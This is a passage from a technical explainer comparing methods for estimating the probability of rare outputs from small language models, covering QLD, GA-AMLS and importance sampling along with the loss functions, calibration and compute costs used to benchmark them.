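With $n=65{,}536$, there are about 4.3 billion pairings, and the smallest possible estimate above zero is $2.3\times10^{-10}$. The convexity of $S$ makes it possible to avoid the slow process of testing each pairing. For a fixed $b$, changing $a$ moves the activation along a straight line, and because $S$ is convex, the values of $a$ that put the activation in $S$ form a single interval. Each rival token sets an upper or lower limit on $a$, and together these limits give the interval's endpoints.

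The method sorts the 65,536 values of $a$ once. For each $b$, it uses binary search to find the two ends in the sorted list, which takes about 16 comparisons per end, and counts the values between them. The searches take about two million comparisons in total, and the running time grows only slightly faster than $n$.

The sorting shortcut that makes QLD fast is why one part has a single dimension and the other has 511. Wu notes that cutting each activation into $k$ parts would give $n^k$ artificial samples, but it would lose this shortcut and require all $k$ parts to be independent of one another. Another variant fitted a Gaussian to one of the two parts so that it could return a positive estimate even when every pairing fell well short of $S$. It did worse than standard QLD.

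### How much recombination can save

Suppose $a$ and $b$ each reduce to one number, both numbers follow independent standard normal distributions, and the target appears when their sum exceeds $5\sqrt2\approx7.07$. The sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, so the threshold is five standard deviations above the mean and the target's probability is about $2.9\times10^{-7}$. Naive sampling needs about 3.5 million draws for one expected hit. With recombination, the expected number of hits from $n$ draws is $n^2\times2.9\times10^{-7}$, which reaches one at about 1,900 draws.

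The saving is possible because neither part has to be extremely large by itself. The sum reaches the threshold if both parts are about 3.54, and a standard normal variable exceeds 3.54 about once in 5,000 draws.

However, 1,900 draws yield only one successful pairing on average, and the estimate would be very noisy. The pairings share their parts, so one unusually large $a$ can produce many successes together, while a sample without one may produce none. The estimate's standard deviation falls to the size of the true probability at about 20,000 draws, compared with 3.5 million for naive sampling. At the benchmark's 65,536 draws, the relative error would be about 55%, which is low enough to estimate the order of magnitude.

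These figures assume that the variance of the sum is split evenly between its two parts. If $a$ accounted for 90% of the variance, the same precision would take about 800,000 draws. If $a$ accounted for all of it, QLD would need 3.5 million draws, as many as naive sampling, because the $n^2$ pairings would give only $n$ different sums.

QLD's choice of direction doesn't guarantee an even split. If the target had only one serious rival, $S$ would effectively have a single flat boundary. The shortest accepting vector would be perpendicular to it, so $a$ alone would determine whether the target won. $b$ matters only if it affects which of several rivals is hardest to beat.

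Wu and Hilton give two conditions for QLD to work well. The two parts must be close to independent, or the estimate will be biased, and they must contribute about equally to the output, or the estimate will be noisy.

### Uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other

Whitening guarantees only that $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated, which rules out a linear relationship between them. They can still be related nonlinearly, and a tail probability can depend heavily on such a relationship.

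Suppose two components are usually small, but on one prompt in a thousand both are large, with independent random signs. They are uncorrelated because, when both are large, their product is positive as often as it is negative. The probability that both are large and positive is $0.001\times\tfrac14=2.5\times10^{-4}$. Each component is large and positive with probability $5\times10^{-4}$. Recombination multiplies these two probabilities and gives $2.5\times10^{-7}$, which is 1,000 times too low.

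Recombination can also overestimate the probability. If the two components have random signs and each is large on one prompt in a thousand, but never on the same prompt, they are again uncorrelated. The true probability that both are large and positive is zero, but recombination estimates it as $2.5\times10^{-7}$.

On the benchmark, Parulekar and Liu found that QLD mostly overestimated, with the worst overestimates for the rarest targets. This could happen if, for example, the target is "cat" and its main rival is "cats". Prompts that strongly favour one probably favour the other too, and whitening removes only the linear part of that connection. QLD can then combine the part of one prompt's activation that favours "cat" with the rest of the activation from a prompt on which "cats" scores low. Such combinations would be more common among the artificial samples than among real activations,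 so "cat" would be the top token too often.

Bias of this kind doesn't shrink as the sample grows. Wu and Hilton found that QLD's performance levelled off with more samples, which they attributed to a failure of the independence assumption. If random noise had been the main source of error, performance should have kept improving.

A later test by Parulekar and Liu also suggests that most of QLD's error comes from the assumption and not from chance. They ran QLD five times on each of 264 targets. The standard deviation between runs was typically at most 0.04 orders of magnitude, or about 10%, while the average error varied between targets by 0.6 to 1.8 orders of magnitude, depending on the model and input distribution. The test may understate the noise, because QLD reuses stored activations and the runs may have shared them, but the gap is wide enough that the conclusion probably still holds.

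### GA-AMLS: reaching the tail in stages

Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), which Parulekar and Liu introduced in July 2026, describes the distribution of activations with an explicit formula and then samples from its tail. It reaches the tail with multilevel splitting, which Webb and colleagues used on images. GA-AMLS applies the splitting to activations, which can change by small amounts in any direction, unlike text, which can only change by whole tokens.

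The method collects 65,536 activations from just before the network's final LayerNorm, which rescales the activation vector before unembedding, while the network runs on ordinary prompts. It whitens these activations and models their distribution, called the prior, by treating each of the 512 whitened coordinates as an independent Student-t variable with 5 degrees of freedom.

Each activation $u$ gets a score $s(u)$, equal to the target's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the target wins when the score reaches zero. This avoids the weakness of ITGIS and MHIS, which follow the target's logit alone. GA-AMLS then proceeds as follows:

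1. Draw 2,000 activations, called particles, from the whitened sample and compute their scores.
2. Set a threshold at the 60th percentile of the scores, or at zero if that is lower. Record the share of particles at or above the threshold, normally about 40%.
3. Discard the particles below the threshold and copy survivors at random until there are 2,000 again.
4. Move each particle through 900 small random steps, refusing any step that would take its score below the threshold. This separates the copies and spreads them over the part of the prior above the threshold.
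5. Compute the new scores and return to step 2, stopping once the threshold has reached zero.

The estimate is the product of the recorded shares:

$$\hat P=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\hat p_k.$$

For instance, 17 rounds with a share of 0.4 and a last round with a share of 0.58 give $0.4^{17}\times0.58\approx10^{-7}$. Each round only requires detecting an event with a probability of at least 40%.

The random steps follow the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. From $u$, it suggests the new position

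$$u'=u+h\,\nabla\log\pi(u)+\sqrt{2h}\,\xi,$$

where $\pi$ is the prior, $h$ sets the step size and $\xi$ is random Gaussian noise. A suggestion that stays above the threshold then goes through an acceptance test like the one in MHIS, which keeps the particles in the proportions that the prior requires. During the first 126 steps of each round, the algorithm adjusts $h$ so that it accepts about 57% of suggestions.

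The gradient here comes from the prior, so it pulls particles back towards ordinary activations, while the rising thresholds move them towards the target. In tuning, the best walk with undirected steps typically had about twice the loss of this one, even though it took twice as many steps.

If the particles mix properly at every stage, multilevel splitting gives an unbiased estimate of the target's probability under the prior. How close that probability is to the one under the network depends on how well the prior describes real activations.

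### How the prior affects the estimate

Parulekar and Liu chose the Student-t prior by tuning. Versions of GA-AMLS with a Gaussian prior had a median loss about five times that of the matching Student-t versions. They also tested the effect of the tail directly on the 2-layer model, using 12 targets from each of three input distributions, and counted how many estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. The results on `hex`, whose prompts consist of hexadecimal characters, were as follows:

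| Degrees of freedom | Chance that one coordinate exceeds 5 | `hex` targets underestimated at least 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.77% | about 0% |
| 5 (default) | 0.21% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.027% | 50% |
| Infinite (Gaussian) | 0.00003% | 92% |

With 12 targets, 8% is one target and 92% is 11. The choice of prior made little difference on `colon` and `english`. A Gaussian prior can seem adequate on English words but fail almost completely on hexadecimal strings, so a tester can't assume that a prior that works on one set of prompts will work on another.

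The test counts only severe underestimates, so it would not show whether 3 degrees of freedom produced overestimates. Parulekar and Liu call the default of 5 a tuned compromise. Their published algorithm keeps each coordinate's scale parameter at 1, which gives the coordinate a variance of 5/3 at 5 degrees of freedom, although the whitened data have a variance of 1. If they used the same scale throughout the test, the variance was 3 at 3 degrees of freedom, and part of the improvement on `hex` may come from the wider distribution overall as well as its heavier tails.

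Like QLD, GA-AMLS relies on the independence assumption, as Parulekar and Liu acknowledge, and in one respect it assumes more. QLD treats $a$ and $b$ as independent but takes each $b$ whole from a real prompt, which preserves any relationships among its 511 dimensions. The default prior in GA-AMLS treats all 512 coordinates as independent. The advantage of GA-AMLS is that its assumption is written as a formula, which a tester can replace.

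Parulekar and Liu tried one such replacement, a joint Student-t distribution with the same 5 degrees of freedom. It scales all the coordinates by a single random factor, so they remain uncorrelated but tend to be large together, much like the two components in the first example above. The share of severe underestimates on `hex` fell from 8% to zero. A change in one target out of 12 is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the other signs that the prior is at fault.

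One of these signs is that the random walk seems to work. In the runs that Parulekar and Liu examined, a particle's score lost its connection to earlier scores within about 9 to 13 steps, far fewer than the 900 in each round. Acceptance rates were also close to the intended 57%, even in runs that badly underestimated the target. These checks make poor exploration a less likely explanation, though they can't prove that the particles explored everything they should have.

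### Activations that no prompt produces

The fitted distribution covers activations that the network may never produce. There are only finitely many prompts of a fixed length, so the real activations form a finite set of points in the 512-dimensional space. QLD and GA-AMLS both reach points outside that set. On the `caps` distribution, for example, QLD can combine one part of an activation from a "He screamed" prompt with the other part from a "She screamed" prompt, and there may be no prompt that produces the result.

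The estimate can still be right despite this, as long as the fit gives the target's region the right total probability. Similarly, a smooth curve can describe the heights of a population well even though most exact heights on the curve belong to nobody. But the fit will give the region too much probability if it extends into parts that prompts seldom or never reach. Even a target that no prompt can produce could get a positive estimate.

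Parulekar and Liu reduce the problem by fitting the prior to activations from the input distribution, so the particles tend to stay near realistic values. But they consider the gap between continuous activations and discrete text a fundamental limitation of all such methods, including QLD. Latent adversarial training, a way of making models more robust, also searches for harmful activations without requiring a prompt that produces them. The Alignment Research Center compares it to sampling from a model of the activations built by adding Gaussian noise to the observed ones.

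The gap also makes the results harder to check. When importance sampling finds a hit, it has a prompt that anyone can run through the model. An activation in the target's region doesn't come with a prompt, and finding one requires the search that activation extrapolation was meant to avoid. Parulekar and Liu therefore recommend using GA-AMLS estimates as diagnostic evidence alongside tests on actual inputs.

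## What the 2024 comparison found

On average, both importance sampling methods did better than QLD on all three models. QLD did better than GLD, which did only slightly better than a constant guess. How much these differences mean depends on how one measures error when the true probabilities range from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$.

### The Itakura–Saito loss

Ordinary squared error would be a poor measure here. Estimating a probability of $10^{-9}$ as $10^{-6}$ is a thousandfold error, but its squared error is about the same as that of estimating $10^{-5}$ as $9\times10^{-6}$, which is only 10% too low. The most common targets would decide the result. Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura–Saito loss, which comes from 1960s research on speech transmission. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, it is

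$$D(p,\hat p)=\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1.$$

The loss is zero when the estimate equals the true probability and positive otherwise. It depends only on the ratio of the two, so a tenfold underestimate gives the same loss at $10^{-9}$ as at $10^{-5}$.

| Size of error | Loss for an underestimate | Loss for an overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 10-fold | 6.70 | 1.40 |
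| 100-fold | 94.4 | 3.6 |
| 1,000-fold | 992 | 5.9 |

Underestimates increase the loss far more than overestimates do because the term $p/\hat p$ grows in proportion to the error. For an overestimate, that term shrinks towards zero and only the logarithm grows.

The loss is also a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster who is unsure of the true value minimizes the expected loss by reporting the value's mean. If a target's probability is equally likely to be $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-9}$, the best report is the mean of the two, about $5\times10^{-6}$.

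### The fitted curve

An estimate of exactly zero has an infinite loss, and several methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore passed each method's raw estimates $x$ through a fitted curve before scoring them:

$$\hat p=a\,x^{c}+b.$$

The constant $b$ sets a floor, so every zero estimate becomes $b$. On a logarithmic scale, $a$ shifts the estimates and $c$ stretches them. Wu and Hilton fitted a separate curve for each method and input distribution on each model, choosing the constants that gave the lowest loss. GLD's formula already contains fitted constants, so it needed no second curve.

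The comparison used leave-one-out cross-validation so that no curve was scored on a target it had been fitted to. This meant fitting the curve to 255 of the 256 targets, scoring it on the remaining one, and repeating until each target had been left out. The fit still requires true probabilities, which a tester would not normally have, and Parulekar and Liu later criticised the benchmark for this.

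The curve also maps every zero estimate from naive sampling to the same number, so the Alignment Research Center uses the constant guess's score as naive sampling's score.

Since the curve can scale all the estimates up or down together, the best fit makes the average of $p/\hat p$ equal to 1. The first and last terms of the loss then cancel on average, leaving the average of $\ln(\hat p/p)$. An average loss of $L$ therefore means that the fitted estimates are too high by a factor of about $e^{L}$, averaged on a logarithmic scale. The loss penalizes underestimates so heavily that the best fit raises all the estimates to avoid a few bad ones.

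### The average results

The table gives each method's Itakura–Saito loss, averaged over the eight input distributions. Lower is better.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

On the 4-layer model, the constant's loss corresponds to overestimating a probability by a factor of about 14, compared with about 9 for QLD and 4.4 for MHIS. QLD's loss was 18% lower than the constant's, and MHIS's was 44% lower. GLD never improved on the constant by much more than 5%.

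The samplers did better than QLD fairly consistently across the 24 pairings of model and input distribution. QLD had a lower loss than both samplers in only one pairing, the 1-layer model on `spanish`, where it scored 1.56 against 1.64 for ITGIS and 2.15 for MHIS. This comparison slightly favors importance sampling because it counts the better of the two samplers each time. Compared with each sampler separately, QLD had a lower loss than ITGIS in five pairings and than MHIS in six.

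The evidence is weakest for the 1-layer model. ITGIS had a lower loss than QLD on five of the eight distributions, but nearly nine-tenths of its average lead came from two of them, `camel` and `icl`.

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, regards the outcome as a negative result for ARC's methods, since QLD, which is based on a presumption of independence, did worse than the importance sampling baseline. More compute would not have changed this, because QLD's loss levelled off above that of the importance sampling methods.

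### How the ranking changes with depth

The gap between QLD and the better of the two samplers grew from 0.33 on the 1-layer model to 0.44 on the 2-layer model and 0.68 on the 4-layer model. ITGIS was the better sampler on the 1-layer model, and MHIS was better on the other two.

From the 1-layer model to the 4-layer model, QLD's loss rose on all eight distributions and ITGIS's rose on seven. MHIS's average loss fell slightly, but its loss rose on five distributions, by 0.35 on average, and fell on the other three (`if`, `caps` and `icl`), by 0.77 on average. Without `icl`, its average would have been 1.59 on the 1-layer model and 1.61 on the 4-layer model, so it is safer to say that MHIS held steady than that it improved.

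The results on the `icl` prompts fit Wu and Hilton's explanation that interactions between tokens matter more in larger models. A model must relate the last letter to the earlier examples to continue the pattern. ITGIS's loss on these prompts rose from 0.80 to 1.64 to 2.30 as the models got deeper, while MHIS's fell from 1.23 to 1.05 to 0.55.

The `english` prompts showed the opposite pattern. ITGIS improved from 1.45 on the 1-layer model to 0.99 on the 4-layer model, while MHIS got worse, from 0.70 to 1.31. These prompts are real words in random order, and perhaps the model's output depends on them in a simpler way. But then it is unclear why ITGIS did worse on the shallowest model.

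Token interactions can't directly explain why QLD got worse, because QLD doesn't linearly approximate each token's effect. QLD's independence assumption may fit the activations of deeper models less well. Any trend with depth is tentative, because the comparison covered only three small models.

### How much depended on the prompts

The averages conceal large differences between input distributions, as the losses for the 4-layer model show.

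| Distribution | Constant | GLD | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `hex` | 2.48 | 2.29 | 2.43 | 2.31 | 2.08 |
| `camel` | 2.49 | 2.33 | 2.45 | 2.09 | 2.30 |
| `colon` | 2.93 | 2.73 | 2.44 | 2.13 | 1.17 |
| `if` | 2.65 | 2.54 | 1.83 | 1.84 | 0.93 |
| `caps` | 2.60 | 2.54 | 2.41 | 2.05 | 1.30 |
| `english` | 2.70 | 2.74 | 1.57 | 0.99 | 1.31 |
| `spanish` | 2.64 | 2.50 | 1.77 | 1.66 | 2.19 |
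| `icl` | 2.50 | 2.19 | 2.39 | 2.30 | 0.55 |

On `icl`, MHIS had a loss of 0.55, the lowest of any method in any of the 24 pairings. QLD was barely better than a constant prediction on `icl` and about as good as one on `hex` and `camel`. The much cruder GLD did better than QLD on all three distributions. QLD was useful mainly on `if`, `english` and `spanish`.

When asked about the spread during a talk, Hilton suggested that some input distributions might be much harder than others. This probably explains part of the spread, since no method did well on `hex` or `camel` with the 4-layer model. But which distributions were hard also depended on the method. Averaged over the three models, MHIS had a lower loss than ITGIS on `hex` (1.66 against 2.34) but a higher loss on `spanish` (2.22 against 1.47). QLD also had a lower loss than MHIS on `spanish` for every model.

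MHIS's loss tended to be higher at higher temperatures, the setting that controls how strongly the method favours prompts with a high target logit. The loss averaged 2.04 in the nine of 24 pairings where Wu and Hilton chose a temperature of 2.24 or more after tuning, and 1.27 in the other 15, where the temperature was 1.50 or less. On `caps`, as the models got deeper, the chosen temperature fell from 3.34 to 1.50 to 1.00, and the loss fell from 2.40 to 1.70 to 1.30.

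A high temperature makes hits rarer in the sample, which could explain the poor results. The high temperature could also be a symptom of another problem, if the random walks got stuck at lower temperatures and tuning selected a higher one because it did less badly. Either way, MHIS may have succeeded on the 4-layer model partly because a low temperature worked on more of the distributions.

The ranking does not seem to result from tuning the methods to particular prompts. On the four distributions that Wu and Hilton used during development, the average losses over all three models were 2.06 for QLD, 1.82 for ITGIS and 1.59 for MHIS. On the four held-out distributions, the averages were 1.91 for QLD, 1.50 for ITGIS and 1.53 for MHIS.

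### The check with squared error in log space

Because the Itakura–Saito loss penalizes underestimates so heavily, Wu and Hilton also scored the methods by squared error in log space, $(\ln p-\ln\hat p)^2$. This measure is symmetric, so a tenfold error in either direction gives a loss of 5.30. However, it isn't a proper scoring rule. If a target is equally likely to have a probability of $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-9}$, the estimate with the lowest expected loss is $10^{-7}$, about one-fiftieth of the expected value.

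They fitted new curves to minimise this loss but kept the temperatures they had chosen using the old loss, which may have slightly disadvantaged the two samplers. The figures in brackets are typical error factors, converted from the square root of the average loss.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 6.47 (13) | 6.87 (14) | 6.98 (14) |
| GLD | 5.77 (11) | 6.12 (12) | 6.33 (12) |
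| QLD | 3.82 (7.1) | 4.94 (9.2) | 4.98 (9.3) |
| ITGIS | 2.22 (4.4) | 3.23 (6.0) | 4.04 (7.5) |
| MHIS | 3.29 (6.1) | 3.16 (5.9) | 2.81 (5.3) |

Both samplers again did better than QLD on every model, and the gap between QLD and the better sampler again grew with depth. QLD no longer did better than both samplers in any pairing. The one exception under the Itakura–Saito loss had been `spanish` with the 1-layer model, where ITGIS now scored 2.12 and QLD 2.97.

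Even the best results were modest. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a behaviour with a true probability of $10^{-7}$ would occur about 250 times a day. With an error typical of MHIS on the 4-layer model, the forecast would be either about 50 or about 1,300. With QLD, it would be about 27 or about 2,300, and with the constant guess about 18 or about 3,500.

The constant does this well only because all the targets lie within four orders of magnitude and it is fitted to that range. A tester who didn't know the range in advance could be wrong by much more.

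MHIS's accuracy on the 4-layer model also varied with the prompts, from a typical error factor of 2.7 on `icl` to more than 10 on `camel`. All these figures are for estimates adjusted with the fitted curve. Without that adjustment, every estimate of zero would have an infinite error on a logarithmic scale.

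## How scoring, calibration and shared computation change the ranking

The 2024 losses measure each method together with its fitted curve. In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu ran ITGIS, MHIS, QLD and their own GA-AMLS on the same models and input distributions, with targets from the same range of probabilities. They scored the raw estimates, and both activation extrapolation methods had lower average losses than either importance sampler.

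### What the fitted curve contributes

Any benchmark needs true probabilities to grade estimates. Parulekar and Liu object that the 2024 procedure also uses them to change the estimates before grading, which someone testing a new model couldn't do.

The curve can correct a constant bias and replace estimates of exactly zero. If a method's estimates were all 30 times too high, the curve would divide them by 30 and the loss would fall to zero. Now suppose a sampler returns zero for 100 of 256 targets, most of them among the rarest. The curve might replace each zero with $10^{-8}$, a reasonable estimate for a rare target, whereas a tester without the curve would have only the zero. Leave-one-out cross-validation doesn't remove this advantage, because the other 255 true values still show the range in which the missing one probably lies.

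The curve cannot correct scatter in the raw estimates, because it gives two targets with the same raw estimate the same fitted estimate, even if their true probabilities differ a thousandfold.

A tester could perhaps fit the curve to more common outputs, whose probabilities naive sampling can measure, and then apply it to rare ones. Wu and Hilton chose their temperatures this way, but neither study reports trying it for the curve. It might not work well for QLD. QLD overestimates the rarest targets the most, so a correction based on common targets would probably be too small. It would also be hard to choose a value to replace estimates of zero using targets that seldom produce them.

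### The Shifted-Power Bregman loss

To score raw estimates, Parulekar and Liu needed a loss that stays finite at zero. Their Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss compares a true probability $p$ with an estimate $\hat p$ as follows:

$$B_\varepsilon(p,\hat p)=\int_p^{\hat p}\frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

The integral adds up a penalty at every value $t$ between the true value and the estimate. The penalty grows with the distance from the true value, and dividing by $(t+\varepsilon)^\alpha$ makes it larger when $t$ is near zero. Underestimates cover values closer to zero, so a larger $\alpha$ penalizes underestimates more heavily relative to overestimates.

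The benchmark score is the average of $p^{\alpha-2}B_\varepsilon(p,\hat p)$ over all targets. The factor $p^{\alpha-2}$ makes a tenfold error count about the same at $10^{-9}$ as at $10^{-5}$. An optional factor, $p^{-\gamma}$, gives rarer targets more weight, but the results below omit it by setting $\gamma=0$.

With no shift ($\varepsilon=0$), setting $\alpha=2$ gives exactly the Itakura–Saito loss that Wu and Hilton used. At $\alpha=1.5$ the weighted loss simplifies to

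$$2\left(\sqrt{\hat p/p}+\sqrt{p/\hat p}-2\right),$$

which is the same for an overestimate and an underestimate of equal size. Errors of 10-fold, 100-fold and 1,000-fold cost about 3, 16 and 59. Parulekar and Liu suggest 1.5 for neutral benchmarking, 1.7 to 2.2 for overseeing a product, and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks, where a tester might accept many false alarms to avoid missing a real danger.

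The paper describes the loss as a proper scoring rule and argues that the weights don't change this, because they don't depend on the estimate. This is true for a forecaster who knows the true probability. But the weights depend on the true probability, which matters if the forecaster is unsure of it. At $\alpha=1.5$, such a forecaster does best by reporting less than the mean of their distribution over that probability, as with squared error in log space. At $\alpha=2$ the weight is always 1, so the problem doesn't arise.

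### The ranking without calibration

The table gives each method's average SPB loss over the eight input distributions. Lower is better.

| Method | $\alpha=1.5$: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | $\alpha=2$: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 7.9 | 2,017 | 857 |
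| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

At $\alpha=1.5$, QLD had a lower loss than both samplers in 22 of the 24 pairings of model and input distribution. The two exceptions were the 1-layer and 2-layer models on the `icl` prompts, where ITGIS had a lower loss than QLD. With the fitted curve and the Itakura–Saito loss, QLD had a lower loss than both samplers in only one pairing.

GA-AMLS had a lower loss than QLD in 20 of the 24 pairings, all except `hex` and `english` on the 2-layer and 4-layer models. The two methods' average losses on the 2-layer model are close only because of `hex`, where GA-AMLS had a loss of 273 and QLD had 66. Over the other seven distributions, GA-AMLS averaged 19 and QLD 52.

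At $\alpha=2$, QLD had the lowest loss of the four methods in every pairing. It tends to overestimate, and this loss penalizes overestimates very lightly. GA-AMLS estimates are centred closer to the true values but are more scattered, and a few that are far too low can dominate the average loss. QLD occasionally has the same problem. With the 2-layer model, its loss was 14,600 on `hex` but between 3 and 5 on four of the other distributions. A single estimate of zero for a target with a probability of about $8\times10^{-7}$ would be enough to explain the `hex` loss.

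Even the winning methods were inaccurate without calibration. At $\alpha=2$, the loss differs from the Itakura–Saito loss only by the small shift, so it is roughly comparable to the 2024 scores. On the 1-layer model, QLD scored 7.9 without calibration and 1.70 with it, while the best constant guess scored 2.49. QLD's uncalibrated loss was not below the best constant's 2024 loss in any of the 24 pairings. At $\alpha=1.5$, answering $10^{-7}$ for every target would score about 5, while GA-AMLS scored 17 at its best.

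A tester couldn't rely on such a constant without knowing the range of the true probabilities. But the comparison shows how large the raw errors were, even for the methods that performed best.

### How much a zero estimate costs

The samplers' losses depend heavily on the shift $\varepsilon$, which determines the loss for an estimate of zero. When the target is well above $\varepsilon$, an estimate of zero gets about the same loss as an estimate of $\varepsilon$ would get without the shift.

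Parulekar and Liu used $3.5\times10^{-12}$ at $\alpha=1.5$, nearly 300 times smaller than the rarest target's probability, and $3.3\times10^{-13}$ at $\alpha=2$. The penalty for a zero estimate then rises steeply with the target's true probability.

| True probability | Cost of a zero at $\alpha=1.5$ | Same, with $\varepsilon$ 100 times larger | Cost of a zero at $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-9}$ | 30 | 1.1 | 3,000 |
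| $10^{-7}$ | 334 | 30 | 303,000 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 3,377 | 334 | 30 million |

At $\alpha=1.5$, a method that returned zero for every target would score roughly 600 to 700. ITGIS scored 707 on the 4-layer model, so its raw estimates were about as bad as returning zero every time. This is consistent with the high temperatures Wu and Hilton chose for ITGIS on some of that model's input distributions, which made it behave much like naive sampling. Parulekar and Liu kept those temperatures, although other temperatures might have worked better for a score without calibration.

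Penalizing zeros has a practical justification, because a tester who took a zero literally would conclude that the behaviour never happens, which could be a dangerous mistake. But a careful tester would more likely read it as "too rare for this method to detect" and replace it with a small number.

Suppose the tester isn't concerned about anything rarer than one in a billion and replaces every zero estimate with $10^{-9}$, which doesn't require knowing any true probabilities. At $\alpha=1.5$, the loss from a zero would fall from 334 to 16 for a target of probability $10^{-7}$, and from 3,377 to 196 for a target of probability $10^{-5}$. Answering $10^{-9}$ for every target would give a loss between 30 and 40, lower than QLD's average on all three models. If most of the samplers' losses come from zeros, as seems likely, this rule could let them match or beat QLD.

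Parulekar and Liu tested their results by varying $\varepsilon$ over four orders of magnitude. At $\alpha=1.5$, GA-AMLS had the lowest loss on the 1-layer and 4-layer models at every $\varepsilon$. At $\alpha=2$, QLD had the lowest loss on all three models for every $\varepsilon$ at or above the default. But the samplers' losses fell steeply as $\varepsilon$ grew, and their ranking against the other methods changed at the largest values. The comparison between GA-AMLS and QLD is therefore more reliable than the finding that both did better than the samplers.

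### Noise in the reference values

The reference probabilities are themselves estimates. At a true probability of $10^{-9}$, they are based on about four hits, which gives a relative error of 48%. The error falls to 15% at $10^{-8}$ and 5% at $10^{-7}$.

Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison without the least reliable targets, and at $\alpha=1.5$ this weakened GA-AMLS's lead over QLD. Their results for different ranges of hit counts show by how much. With targets from all eight distributions pooled, the average losses are as follows:

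| Model | All targets: QLD | All targets: GA-AMLS | At least 50 hits: QLD | At least 50 hits: GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67 | 17 | 37 | 17 |
| 2 layers | 53 | 40 | 31 | 51 |
| 4 layers | 47 | 21 | 27 | 23 |

Removing targets with fewer than 50 hits reverses the methods' ranking on the 2-layer model and reduces a large lead to a small one on the 4-layer model.

Noise is probably not the main reason. At $\alpha=1.5$, a 48% error alone adds less than 0.1 to the loss, while QLD's average loss on targets with fewer than 20 hits was between 95 and 139. The filter removes the noisiest targets, but these are also the rarest, where QLD overestimates the most. Among targets with 50 to 200 hits, whose reference values are fairly reliable, GA-AMLS still had a lower loss on all three models. QLD did better only on the most common targets, those with at least 2,000 hits, and only on the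 2-layer and 4-layer models. GA-AMLS's advantage therefore seems real but limited to the rarer targets.

### An error in the QLD code

Parulekar and Liu also found and fixed an error in the public code for QLD. The error affected the search for the shortest accepting vector, which sets the direction along which QLD splits the activations. The search repeatedly checks whether a point satisfies the inequalities that make the target the top token. The code counted some inequalities as violated when the point only just satisfied them, although it should have ignored even very small violations.

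QLD can validly split the activations along any direction, so the error would not have made its estimates meaningless, but it could have made them less accurate by leading to a worse direction. Parulekar and Liu say that the fix improves QLD relative to the 2024 results, but they don't give scores before and after it under the same loss.

Wu and Hilton had noted that they found a few minor bugs in the same tolerance check after running the experiments, and that they did not expect the bugs to have affected the results. Wu's 2025 thesis reprints the original losses with the same note, and Hilton still presented the 2024 ranking in an October 2025 talk. No one appears to have published a rerun of the 2024 procedure with the corrected code, so it is unclear how much of QLD's deficit came from the error.

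### What each estimate costs

In their 2024 comparison, Wu and Hilton gave each method roughly 65,536 model calls per target, but QLD can share its calls between targets. The activations it collects don't depend on the target token, so they reused one set of 65,536 calls for all 256 targets of an input distribution. ITGIS and MHIS need new prompts for each target. For 256 targets, ITGIS uses $2^{24}$ calls, or about 16.8 million, and MHIS uses about 25 million. Both also need backward passes, which QLD doesn't need.

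With 16.8 million runs, naive sampling would produce a token of probability $6\times10^{-8}$ about once on average, and the same runs could be used to estimate every target's probability. About half of the benchmark's targets have probabilities above $5\times10^{-8}$. The estimates would be crude, with a relative error of about 24% at $10^{-6}$, but far better than a constant guess for the most common targets. The constant guess is therefore a reasonable substitute for naive sampling when a tester wants to estimate one target, but too weak a baseline when the tester wants to estimate all 256.

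QLD would not necessarily benefit from an equal total compute budget, since its performance levels off with more samples. Its advantage is reaching that level with little compute.

Parulekar and Liu timed all four methods. The times below are for the 2-layer model and exclude the shared runs that collect activations for QLD and GA-AMLS. The last column is the time per target multiplied by 256.

| Method | Time per target | Time for 256 targets |
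|---|---|---|
| QLD | 1.3 seconds | 6 minutes |
| ITGIS | 72 seconds | 5 hours |
| MHIS | 132 seconds | 9 hours |
| GA-AMLS | 408 seconds | 29 hours |

GA-AMLS makes no more model calls than QLD, but it evaluates the final layer tens of millions of times per target as its particles move. Based on the study's figures, one estimate takes about as much arithmetic as running the 2-layer model on 7.6 million prompts. Estimates for 256 targets would take as much as running it on nearly 2 billion prompts, close to half the number used to compute the reference values. GA-AMLS would compare better on a deeper model, where a full run takes more arithmetic but evaluating the final layer doesn't necessarily.

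Sharing computation also matters when a tester changes the definition of a harmful output. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) studies this for random replies to a fixed prompt. The method generates many partial replies with the original model and gives each a probability weight. At intervals, it uses the model's internal representations to group the replies by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event. It then copies replies in some groups and drops replies in others, keeping each group's total weight the same. The estimate is the total weight of the finished replies that meet the definition.

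Because these weights don't depend on the definition, the same replies give an unbiased estimate for a new one. The estimate may be less precise, since the method used the old definition to choose which replies to copy. Liu and colleagues note that methods with a custom proposal distribution may fail when the definition changes. A proposal designed to produce one kind of output may rarely produce another, and the few hits could have very large weights.

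### Corrected and raw estimates

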